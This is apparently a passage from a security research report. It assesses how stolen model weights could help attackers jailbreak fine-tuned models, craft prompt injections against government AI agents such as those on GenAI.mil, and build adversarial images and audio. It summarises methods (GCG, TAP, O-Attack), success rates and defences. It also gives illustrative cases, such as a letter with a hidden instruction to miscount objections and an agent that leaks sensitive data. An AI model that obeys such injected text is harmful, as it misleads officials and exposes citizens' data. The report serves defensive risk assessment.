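| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 77% |
| Fine-tuning, then 8-bit weights | 76% |
| Fine-tuning, then 4-bit weights | 74% |
| Fine-tuning, then RLHF | 67% |
| Fine-tuning with 1,000 added examples of refusals | 65% |
| Fine-tuning with 1,000 added examples labelled by intent | 60% |
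| "Circuit breaker" training, which disrupts internal states linked to harmful output | 59% |

*Averages over the eight base models, calculated from the published results. The LoRA, quantisation and RLHF rows use one fine-tuning dataset and the safety-training rows use all five.*

LoRA and quantisation made almost no difference to the attacks' success rate. RLHF lowered it by 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. The RLHF procedure penalised the model for moving far from its starting point, which may have preserved some of the old weaknesses.

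The extra safety training lowered attack success by 11 to 17 points on average. That is a modest drop, given that the training targeted this kind of failure and the attacker had not adapted to it. An attacker who knew about the retraining could also switch methods. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, extra safety training made a Qwen3 model harder to jailbreak with readable prompts but easier to jailbreak with GCG.

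All of this fine-tuning was light. The main experiments made one pass through datasets of 8,000 to 80,000 examples. When the researchers varied the number of passes and the size of the training steps for one Llama 2 7B model, the attacks' success rate stayed much the same. Attacks on two models with 70 billion weights succeeded 52% to 64% of the time, but the researchers fine-tuned those models only with LoRA, the method that changes a model least. Full fine-tuning of a model that large could stop more of the attacks.

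### The same problem in speech recognition

Fine-tuned speech recognition models have the same weakness. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of four public models, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The simulated attacker used the original public model's gradients to add nearly imperceptible noise to a recording. The goal was to ruin the transcript, which is easier than making the model write a chosen sentence.

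The measure was the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and $N$ is the number of words actually spoken. It can exceed 100% because a model can insert any number of extra words.

On clean recordings, the fine-tuned models had an average error rate of 16.4%. Noise built using the public models raised it to 92.6%. The public models averaged 136% with the same noise, so fine-tuning weakened the attack but still left the transcripts useless. Nafez and colleagues report that models remained vulnerable after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

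Their defence, TransferBreaker, builds the expected attack into the fine-tuning. In simplified form, it minimises

$$L(x) + \lambda_1 L(x+\delta) + \lambda_2 \, \frac{1}{d} \left\lVert h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x) \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $L(x)$ is the transcription loss on a clean recording $x$, and $L(x+\delta)$ is the loss on the same recording with adversarial noise $\delta$. In the last term, $h_t(x+\delta)$ is the fine-tuned model's activations on the noisy recording, $h_b(x)$ is the base model's activations on the clean one, and $d$ is the number of activations compared. This term penalises noise that shifts the model's internal representation of the sound. The factors $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the second and third terms. About half of the noise comes from the base model's gradients alone, and the rest from a mixture of the base and fine-tuned models' gradients.

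TransferBreaker cut the average error rate under attack to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary adversarial training, which designs its noise to fool the model being trained. But TransferBreaker also raised the error rate on clean recordings from 16.4% to 18.9%.

An attacker who knows the training recipe can do better by applying it to the public model with their own data, then building the noise on the result. This gave error rates of 37% to 49% against three of the defended models in Polish and Portuguese, compared with 17% to 33% for noise built on the unmodified public models. The defence still helps against this attacker, but it assumes that the finished weights stay secret. Nafez and colleagues chose not to defend equally against every possible noise because they thought this would constrain the model too much. Someone who steals the finished weights can therefore search for noise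 that the training left out.

### A secret change before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues propose a defence for language models that also relies on a secret. Before fine-tuning, the operator rearranges and rescales the base model's weights without changing any output, and keeps the details as a secret key. Fine-tuning then starts from weights that the attacker does not have.

The rearrangement works because the order of the units inside a layer doesn't matter. Part of each layer calculates

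$$W_2 \, \sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed function that acts on each unit separately. If a matrix $P$ shuffles the units, then replacing $W_1$ with $PW_1$, $b_1$ with $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^{\top}$ gives the same result. The rescaling applies to the parts of the model that direct attention, where the model multiplies pairs of quantities together. The operator multiplies one of each pair by a secret factor and divides the other by it.

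An invented example with two weights shows why rescaling matters only after further training. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, so its output is 6 times the input. A rescaled version that multiplies by 20 and then by 0.3 gives the same output. If a training step then raises every weight by 0.1, the original model multiplies its input by $2.1 \times 3.1 = 6.51$, while the rescaled one multiplies it by $20.1 \times 0.4 = 8.04$.

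By the same reasoning, shuffling alone should have no effect. Standard training treats every unit alike, so training the shuffled model would produce the same model as training the original, only with its units shuffled. The protection probably comes from the rescaling.

On the four base models in the main results, the defence cut the success rate of probe-guided attacks from 67–89% to 18–31%. Across all eight models, the rate after the defence was 16–34%. The models did about as well as before on mathematics, but the share of valid code fell by three to four percentage points in two programming tests.

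The strength of this defence is puzzling. Attacks built on an unrelated base model often succeeded more than 60% of the time against unprotected models, so a model fine-tuned from a disguised copy of its base seems harder to attack from that base than an unrelated model is. The rescaling may have caused training to move the model further from its base, or it may have made the fine-tuned model harder to jailbreak by any method. Running the same search directly on the protected models would help distinguish these explanations.

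Tan and colleagues also tested an attacker who guesses the key. For each of three base models, they drew ten random keys, fine-tuned practice models from the resulting weights and attacked again. With the best guess for each target, the average success rate was 29.9%, about five percentage points higher than without guessing. Each guess took about 12 processor-hours.

Theft of the altered weights is a more serious problem. The researchers concede that someone with white-box access to the protected model could approximate the key. A thief who has the protected base model hardly needs the key, because they can fine-tune practice models from the same starting point as the operator. A thief who has the finished assistant doesn't need it at all, because they can search for jailbreaks on the target's own weights. The defence therefore helps only if the original base model is all that leaks and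 the operator applied the defence before fine-tuning. Applying it to a finished model would leave all its outputs unchanged, including its answers to jailbreaks.

A ministry that fine-tunes through a commercial provider can't apply the defence, because it never handles the weights. The provider could use a different key for each customer, but it would have to store the keys and the altered weights away from the original, because the defence would fail if a thief got all of them in one break-in.

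### A new version of a commercial model

Google's tests on Gemini are the closest evidence of how well attacks built on one commercial model work on its successor. Shi and colleagues tested 1,799 prompts containing hidden instructions that they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks tried to make the model leak private data through five tools that Google had left out of Gemini 2.5's adversarial training. They succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, so an attacker who kept using the old prompts would have succeeded about four-fifths less often.

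The researchers then built new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, using TAP, an actor-critic method and beam search. In the actor-critic method, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements based on the estimated probability that the target will obey. Beam search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability.

| Method | Email: 2.0 | Email: 2.5 | Calendar: 2.0 | Calendar: 2.5 |
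|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

*Success of the best injection that each method found in each version, when the goal was to leak a passport number.*

The update stopped almost all of the gibberish injections that beam search produces, but readable injections regained much of their success. Finding the best readable ones with TAP took 2,160 queries in each setting, fewer than on Gemini 2.0. TAP did much better with the calendar than with email, possibly because Google's adversarial training had included only the email tool. That explanation is uncertain, because the actor-critic method lost about 38% of its success in both settings.

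Gemini 2.5 was a more capable model, and Google had also trained it on attacks like these. The tests don't separate the effects of these two changes. Shi and colleagues suspect that the greater capability offset some of the training's benefit, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. They tested both models without the public product's guardrails.

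GCG suffixes failed to transfer between Llama 2 models, and the under-trained tokens stopped working in Claude 3, which also suggests that separate training runs break narrow attacks. Attacks in ordinary language depend less on the details of one model, so a new version is less likely to stop them.

With only the old weights, a thief who sends one old injection to the new model has an 18% chance of success. Sending five different ones raises the chance of at least one success to 63% ($1 - 0.82^5 \approx 0.63$), or less if the same change defeats several of them. To do better, the thief has to build new attacks on the new version, either by querying it through an account, where the provider can watch, or by stealing the weights again.

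### Stealing the fine-tuned version, or coming back for the next one

Fine-tuning doesn't make attacks less effective if the thief steals the ministry's own fine-tuned model. The copy then has the same weights as the target, so only the system around the model can make an attack tested on the copy fail.

Stealing a LoRA add-on may also be easier to hide than copying the terabytes of a leading developer's base model, because the add-on is far smaller. For a model with 7 billion weights, an add-on 0.06% of that size has about 4 million weights. At 16-bit precision it takes up roughly eight megabytes, which would fit in an email attachment. If the base model is public or the thief already has it, the add-on is all they need to reproduce the fine-tuned model. Operators therefore have reason to guard add-ons as closely as the full model.

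A copy of one customer's version also helps an attacker target other customers' versions. Tan and colleagues built attacks on one fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and tried them on others from the same base. The attacks had moderate success on every version.

A thief with lasting access to the developer's systems could take each new version as it appears, so that their copy again exactly matches the deployed model. The results from Gemini 2.5 suggest that new attacks would soon follow, since the researchers built theirs without the weights. The thief could also test old attacks on each new copy, record which ones survive the updates, and train probes to predict survival, much as Tan and colleagues did with their practice models. Nobody in these studies tested such probes across successive versions of a commercial model, and the probes might fail after a large change in training.

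### Replacing the model after a theft

Stopping an attack built on stolen weights requires changing the model's behaviour, unlike replacing a stolen password, which leaves the rest of a service unchanged. As the secret rescaling shows, a developer can change the weights while keeping every output the same, but every attack then works as before. After a change that does stop an attack, the operator must test the assistant again before relying on it.

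Fine-tuning the same base model again on different documents is the quickest response, but it would probably give little protection, because most of Tan and colleagues' strongest attacks still worked after fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning took about 45 minutes on eight processors for a model with 7 billion weights. Fine-tuning a secretly rescaled base model instead would protect better for the same effort, provided the thief has only the original base model.

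Retraining for safety takes longer but can be more precise after a theft, because the developer knows which model the thief is studying. The developer can search the same weights for failures, train against them and then check whether they are gone. The check has to include newly built attacks as well as the old ones. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's security if they had stopped at the 18%.

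A newly trained model differs most from the stolen one, but a model released under a new name may just be the stolen model trained further, in which case it may inherit many of the same weaknesses. Few developers could afford to train a leading model from scratch in response to a theft. They are more likely to bring forward a successor already in development, or the ministry could move to another company's model. In either case, testers can run the attacks that worked on the stolen model against the candidate before the switch and measure how many still work.

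Replacing the model also takes time. Many customers stay on a numbered version because they have tested their products with it, and those who fine-tuned the old model have to repeat the work on the new one. Until all these customers switch, the stolen copy still matches a model in service. If nobody notices the theft, this lasts until the developer retires the version for some other reason, so a fixed retirement date limits the damage from undiscovered thefts.

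## Could prompt injections prepared offline hijack government agents?

An attacker who has found prompt injections that work on a stolen copy still has to deliver one to the deployed model. This is easier when the model is an agent that reads outside material. Anyone can write to a public agency, and an AI assistant may read the letter before any official does.

### How an injection reaches an agent

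Suppose a transport agency plans to move a bus stop and asks the public for comments. An AI agent opens each letter, records whether the writer supports the move, and drafts a summary for the official in charge. The agent works in a loop. Its model receives standing instructions, a list of tools and the official's request, and replies with the name of a tool and the details it needs. Software runs the tool and adds the result, here the text of a letter, to the model's input. The model then reads the whole input again and chooses its next action.

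The danger comes from how the software assembles that input. Hofer and colleagues explain that it joins the instructions, the request and the letter into one sequence of tokens, with only special markers to show where each part begins. The model processes all the parts the same way, so it may act on a sentence in the letter as though the official had written it.

Suppose a shop owner who would benefit from the move hides a sentence in a letter, telling the assistant to count objections as support. The attempt can fail at several points. The mail system may strip out hidden text before the model processes it. The model may treat the sentence as part of the letter and might mention it in the summary. If the model follows the instruction, it still has to call the right tool with the right record numbers, and the software has to allow the change. If the attempt succeeds, the official gets a summary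 that reports broad support and has little reason to open the letters.

The possible harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A hijacked agent that can only write summaries can mislead the official who reads them. One that can also send email could disclose residents' addresses, and one that can run code could give the attacker a way into the agency's computers.

An injection can also remain active after the task it first disrupts. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious email entered the database that an email assistant searched for background information. The assistant then wrote new emails that contained sensitive information and the same malicious prompt.

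### What an outsider has to know

The shop owner would be more likely to succeed if they knew something about the agent's tools, the official's request and the format in which the model receives messages. A thief may find the standard format in files stored with the weights, but those files would not describe the agency's tools or the official's request.

The attacker doesn't need all the details, because the agent's input describes the tools and often contains the relevant names and record numbers. An injection can therefore state a goal and leave the model to work out how to achieve it. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who could watch what the agent did but knew neither the system prompt nor the user's request. Their injections succeeded in 17.5% to 47.8% of cases on four Chinese models.

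The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that an injection can work in settings its builders had not prepared for. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built by researchers at ETH Zurich that covers office work, banking, travel booking and team messaging.

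The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The best succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, so CAISI concludes that an attacker may not need detailed information about the target's environment. Anthropic has since replaced the model.

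### What automated search achieved

Hofer and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare gradient search with black-box search. For each of the four workplaces, they paired each of five ordinary tasks with each of four malicious goals, making 80 pairs. An official's task might be to find out who is attending an event, while the attacker's goal is to make the agent send an email. They ran four separate searches per pair and tried each resulting injection six times. Software then checked whether the agent had carried out the malicious action, so a model that only promised to do it did not count as hijacked.

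The gradient method was adapted from GCG and the black-box method from TAP. Some searches produced an injection for one known task, and others a universal injection for many tasks.

| Search | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one task | 23.0% | Under 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Under 1% |
| TAP, one task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

*Attack success rates. The researchers had no gradients for GPT-5, so they tried injections that GCG had built on open-weight models.*

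TAP did about twice as well as GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, without using the weights. Hofer and colleagues also replaced the token swaps that GCG chooses using gradients with random ones. In the two settings where they tried this, office work and team messaging, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and ordinary GCG about 25%.

These averages combine workplaces with very different results. TAP hijacked about 67% of the messaging tasks on Qwen3-4B when it searched for an injection for each task separately. Office work, which most resembles the bus stop case, was the hardest to attack, and universal GCG did at least as well as TAP there. Black-box search may therefore have a smaller advantage against an assistant that handles correspondence.

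Different kinds of text also worked on the two models. Qwen3-4B often obeyed injections that falsely claimed authority, while GPT-5 mostly ignored these and continued with the user's task. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary business content that made the harmful action seem a normal part of the job. An agency could screen letters for text that sounds like a command, but this would do little against an injection that reads like a routine letter. GPT-5 also often asked for more details before acting, which stopped many attacks.

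The success of universal injections depended much more on the quality of the model that wrote them. When GPT-5 wrote them instead of the weaker GPT-5-mini, their success rate rose from 10.7% to 45.2% on Qwen3-4B and from 0.4% to 4.7% on GPT-5. The writing model sometimes refused to write injections, and in a few cases it included a warning to the target not to trust the injection.

### What people found in competition

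Human attackers have tried far more injections than these searches did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over several weeks. The scenarios covered office tools, programming and operating a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

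The participants hijacked every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including early drafts. Participants submitted about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and about 13% of those succeeded.

Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants saw the whole conversation before the injection point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, although they did not see full descriptions of the tools. A stranger writing to an agency would know much less. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, and using it might have made them harder to fool. Still, even a low success rate matters for an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day.

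An earlier Gray Swan contest, which drew about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, suggests that an outsider may do better by hiding instructions in a document than by messaging the agent directly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attempts to make agents disclose confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time through outside material and 7.8% through direct messages.

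Gray Swan has since repeated the injection competition with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. It also announces a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, including the software around the model. Such a contest would be closer to an attack on government agents than tests that simulate an agent's surroundings.

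### Moving an injection to another model

Hofer and colleagues also tested whether GCG injections built on Qwen3-4B would work on seven other models. They used 20 pairs of tasks and included only searches that had succeeded at least once on Qwen3-4B, so the rates on that model are higher than the earlier ones.

| Target | One-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, where GCG built them | 61.3% | 47.5% |
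| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The injections kept a good part of their effect on other Qwen models but lost nearly all of it on models outside the Qwen family. On the larger Qwen3-32B, universal injections kept about three-quarters of their original success rate, while one-task injections kept about 40%. A thief who expects the agency to use a slightly different version of the model may therefore do better with a universal injection, even if it works less often on the stolen copy.

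This test used only gibberish from GCG and only one small source model. Readable injections from TAP might have transferred better, but Hofer and colleagues did not test those across models. The competition helps fill this gap, because people wrote its injections. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful ones on all 13 models and two others. None of the injections that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much larger open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other direction, the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Participants could adapt a trick from one model to the next, which may have inflated success rates like these.

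An attacker who practises prompt injections on a weak public model will probably struggle against a robust commercial one. They need to test injections on the robust model itself, through an account or on stolen weights. Injections that beat it may also work on agents built on weaker models.

Some families of injections were unusually general. One group of nearly identical texts, all from one participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A new model version can help the defender substantially. In the rerun, the collected injections succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not part of the competition.

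### What the exact weights would add

None of these studies gave an attacker the weights of a leading commercial model. Hofer and colleagues' result for GPT-5 is the closest automated test, since TAP searched directly on the target. A thief could run the same search unobserved and for much longer, so their figure of about 4.7% is a reasonable starting estimate rather than an upper limit. That figure averages very uneven results. The universal injections hijacked the agent at least once in 30% of the task pairs, compared with about 14% for injections aimed at one task, but they succeeded less consistently in the pairs where they worked.

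The competition gives a better idea of how much private practice would help an attacker. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and succeeded roughly 60 times. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful injections on the model they had originally beaten, those for the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half of the time. If a thief used stolen weights to rebuild the agent exactly, made the same 12,000 attempts on it, and sent an agency only the successful injections, each would succeed about 100 times as often as an average attempt in the competition.

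An exact rebuild is difficult, though, and the thief may also find no injection that works for a particular goal. Participants failed to hijack Opus 4.5 in 24 of 37 scenarios, with an average of about 320 attempts per scenario. A thief could make far more attempts but might still fail at some goals.

An attacker who practised through an ordinary account, rather than offline with stolen weights, would leave a record that the developer could learn from. Competitions also give developers such a record. Gray Swan gave each company the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute.

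Gradients mattered little on Qwen3-4B. They could matter more on a frontier model, but Hofer and colleagues could not test this without the weights of one. A thief could also use stolen weights for TAP by editing one copy of the model so that it no longer refuses, then having it write injections against an unedited copy. Universal injections improved so much with a stronger writer that this might help a thief who otherwise had only weaker open-weight models, though nobody in these studies tried it.

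An attacker may have to send even a reliable injection in several letters before one works. CAISI repeated attacks for five malicious goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked. The smaller rise means some attacks kept failing however often CAISI repeated them. A thief could find and discard those beforehand by testing them on the stolen copy.

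### Which government agents are publicly known

The best-documented large deployment is GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's portal for commercial AI. The department opened it to more than three million staff and contractors in December 2025, starting with Google's Gemini, and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are allowed to handle sensitive unclassified data. Claude is not included because Anthropic and the department had a dispute over limits on its use.

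Many of these products' features are ordinary chat with files, so the products are more assistants than agents. The clearest exception is Agent Designer, a Google tool that builds agents from staff members' plain-language descriptions. When the department introduced it in March 2026, its technology office said the agents could "perform multi-step tasks, ingest various data sources, and be shared with teams" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

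| System | Material it can read | Documented uses or features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini with Agent Designer | Sensitive unclassified documents and images, various data sources | Multi-step tasks, memos, reports, summaries |
| ChatGPT Mil | Files that staff provide | Chat, projects, custom assistants for repeated work |
| Grok for Government | Sensitive unclassified data | Reasoning, lasting projects, reusable playbooks |
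| AI tools in US state governments | Documents and email | Summaries, replies to email, code, schedules |

Staff adopted the tool quickly. By mid-April they had built more than 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions, a Pentagon official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Many of the agents were probably experiments, since the average was only about 11 sessions per agent. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, which Google sponsored, later put the number of agents at more than half a million.

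Most of the published examples are office work. DefenseScoop reported that the department's own examples include after-action reports. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* adds that agents can summarise action items and draft award submissions, while staff use Gemini more broadly to process long documents and draft plans for buying equipment. A supplier could put a prompt injection in a proposal, which it writes itself and expects officials to read, but an outsider has almost no way to put one in an officer's own notes.

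State governments may be easier to reach. In a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers in US states and territories, 82% said their employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. Help Net Security's account of a Center for Internet Security report lists answering email among the uses. The account gives no figure for how many of these tools can send a reply without a person checking it.

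Federal officials disagree about how much freedom to give AI agents. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, says he would not give an agent his own access rights, but he doubts that his department has the staff to keep a person involved at every step. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection says a person must always be involved. In the bus stop case, Rojas's approach would limit which records the assistant could change, and Phogat's would give an official a chance to stop the change. Both safeguards work whatever the attacker knows about the model, as long as software outside the model enforces the access limits and the official actually looks at the letters.

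Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate was more pessimistic at an event in December. He said that agents often lack identities of their own, that organisations see little of what they do, and that nobody can quickly switch off a hijacked one. MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn* also reports that Appgate is developing an automatic off switch, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

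The public descriptions of GenAI.mil leave unclear what an attacker would most need to know: whether any of its agents read outside email automatically, send messages beyond the department, or change official records without approval, and which model versions they run. The US military's Joint Base San Antonio describes Gemini on the portal as a specialised version, which could mean that its weights differ from the commercial model's or only that the software around them does. If the weights are the same, an attacker who prepared an injection on a stolen copy of the commercial model would be uncertain only about the agent's surroundings.

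## Do adversarial images and audio carry over to multimodal models in defence and intelligence use?

A supplier's proposal may contain photographs as well as text, and Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal accepts both. Photographs are useful to an attacker who has the weights, because gradient-based attacks work much better on pixels than on words.

### How a picture or a sound reaches the language model

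A model that takes pictures or sounds as well as text is called multimodal. Most multimodal models that read pictures have three parts. An encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that represent its contents. A small connector converts those lists into the form that the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes them together with the user's question. In symbols, the answer is

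$$y = h\big(p(e(x)),\, q\big),$$

where $x$ is the picture, $q$ is the question, $e$ is the encoder, $p$ is the connector and $h$ is the language model.

Suppose an intelligence analyst uploads an aerial photograph of army lorries and asks what vehicles it shows. An attacker has altered the photograph so that the encoder produces nearly the same numbers as for a picture of parked school buses. Everything after the encoder works from those numbers, so the model will probably report buses. This attack requires the encoder's weights but not the language model's.

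Developers often save a lot of training by starting from a public encoder. For images, this is most often CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) lists 11 open models or model families, ten of which use CLIP or a variant in at least one version. Similarly, some language models that accept speech, such as Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, use an encoder taken from OpenAI's public Whisper model. An outsider usually doesn't know which encoder a commercial product uses, but that encoder may have learned much the same features as a public one from similar pictures.

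A shared encoder appears to give many systems the same weakness. How much this helps an attacker depends on whether they want the model to misdescribe an image or to break its rules.

### Jailbreak pictures that worked on one model only

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for image jailbreaks, which are pictures that make a model answer harmful requests. They attacked and tested more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. They used gradients to search for universal pictures, each of which had to make harmful answers more likely for many requests and, in some runs, on several models. Claude 3 Opus then scored the replies, and a reply scored well only if it was harmful and would help the person asking.

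The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. The search succeeded on every model in fewer than 500 rounds, whether or not its language model had gone through safety training. A single picture worked for many different requests on the model it was made for, but it had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or the same language model.

Building a picture to attack several models at once didn't help it carry over to other models. The researchers made three groups of eight models and built one picture for each group. Each picture jailbroke all eight models in its group, on requests the researchers had not used to build it, but failed on every model outside the group. Breaking eight models took about as many rounds of optimization as breaking one.

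The researchers then studied more closely related models, which started from the same encoder, language model and connector and differed in one detail of their later training.

| Model on which the picture was tried | Score for harmful, useful replies |
|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | About 87.5% |
| A model trained on additional data | 40% to 60% |
| The attacked model after three passes through its training data instead of one | About 40% |
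| A model whose connector was trained alone first | No transfer |

*Without the attack, models in the second row scored about 15% and the model in the third row about 30%.*

The picture's effect was strongest on versions saved soon after the attacked one and faded steadily as training continued. After three passes, the score was only about ten points higher than without an attack.

Attacking several near-identical models at once worked much better. Schaeffer and colleagues took nine such models, set one aside as the target and built an image to attack the other eight. The target's score came close to the maximum unless the target was the model whose connector had first been trained alone, in which case no number of surrogates helped.

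That exception suggests that the connector matters more than the encoder. Training the connector separately amounts to giving it a different starting point, and this alone was enough to stop transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that a picture gives the search too much freedom. A GCG suffix of 20 tokens has roughly $10^{100}$ possible forms, while a picture of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours has

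$$256^{512 \times 512 \times 3} \approx 10^{1{,}900{,}000}.$$

There are so many possible images that the search can easily find one that exploits the quirks of eight models but has no effect on a ninth.

These failures matter little to an attacker who has the deployed model's exact weights, because the images always worked on the model they were built on. They matter more if the operator has since retrained the model. Probe-guided text attacks kept most of their success after light fine-tuning, whereas these images lost most of theirs after two more training passes. The comparison isn't quite fair, since those passes were part of the model's main multimodal training and probably changed it more than a ministry's fine-tuning would. A thief could also fine-tune several copies of the stolen model in different ways and optimise one image against all of them. The result with eight related models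 makes this look promising, though Schaeffer and colleagues did not try it on a commercial model.

The models in the study were also easier targets than commercial ones. They had received no safety training as complete multimodal systems, and joining a language model to an encoder tends to undo some of the language model's earlier training. Schaeffer and colleagues say that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks, and they do not claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible.

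Niu and colleagues (2024) had already reported that pictures built on three versions of MiniGPT-4, an open model, also jailbroke other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt the result, partly because Niu and colleagues counted any reply, even nonsense, as a success unless it opened with a stock refusal, and gave no success rates for the same requests without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent the request from one of the published examples to the same target model without a picture, the reply was nearly identical to the published one.

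### Making commercial models describe a different picture

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports far more transfer, and to current commercial models. Its O-Attack starts with two unrelated pictures, such as a butterfly and a man asleep among cats. It makes small changes to the butterfly picture until three public CLIP encoders represent it much like the cat picture. It favours changes that have the same effect on all three encoders and on many crops of the picture. It never queries the commercial model. The attack succeeds if that model then describes the altered butterfly picture much as it describes the cat picture.

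Across ten commercial models, O-Attack succeeded 77% of the time on average, compared with 66% for the best earlier method. Its success rate ranged from 62% on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 86% on xAI's Grok. Some targets were light versions, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the results may not hold for the largest model in each family.

Success also depended on how much the attack could change each pixel.

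| Largest change, as a share of the brightness range | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 52% | 40% | 25% | 48% |
| 5% | 64% | 63% | 67% | 67% |
| 6% | 77% | 82% | 80% | 81% |

These rates depend on a generous definition of success. A judge model compares the two descriptions and gives a similarity score $s_i$ from 0 to 1 for each altered picture. The success rate at a threshold $\tau$ is

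$$\text{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of pictures with } s_i > \tau}{\text{number of pictures}},$$

and Nie and colleagues set $\tau$ at 0.5. Suppose five altered pictures score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5 the success rate is 80%, at 0.65 it is 40%, and at 0.8 it is 20%, although the model's replies are the same each time. In the study, success rates on many models fell almost to zero at the strictest thresholds.

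A description can score just above 0.5 and still be muddled. When Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a motorboat to resemble one of sheep in a field, several models described sheep inside a red truck or trailer, and one described the picture as a surreal edit. An analyst who read that would probably look at the photograph. A thief who needs a clean, believable description would therefore succeed less often than 77% of the time.

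Two other tests used stricter measures. The first asked ordinary questions about pictures, and the attack cut the average accuracy of six commercial models from 61% to 16%. The second asked models whether a picture contained illegal activity, violence, sexual material or shocking content. The attack cut the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 detected from 76% to 9%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 66% to 1%. This result is the most relevant to someone who wants to hide lorries from an automated search. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably protect them, and on GPT-5.5 it raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 70%.

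These results don't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, because changing a model's description of an image is much easier than jailbreaking it. Any competent encoder has to represent cats differently from butterflies, so changes that make a picture look like cats to three encoders have a fair chance of working on a fourth. Pictures don't normally represent a harmful answer to a written request, so a jailbreak has to exploit how one particular encoder, connector and language model work together. Earlier research fits this explanation. Of 18 papers that Schaeffer and colleagues compare, four report clear transfer. Three of those include attacks on the model's description of an image, and the fourth is the disputed work by Niu and colleagues.

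The two studies also used different methods. O-Attack limits the size of the change and rewards agreement between encoders, so the search has less freedom to exploit the quirks of one model. Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested that extra constraints like these might be necessary. Neither team tried O-Attack's approach on jailbreaks.

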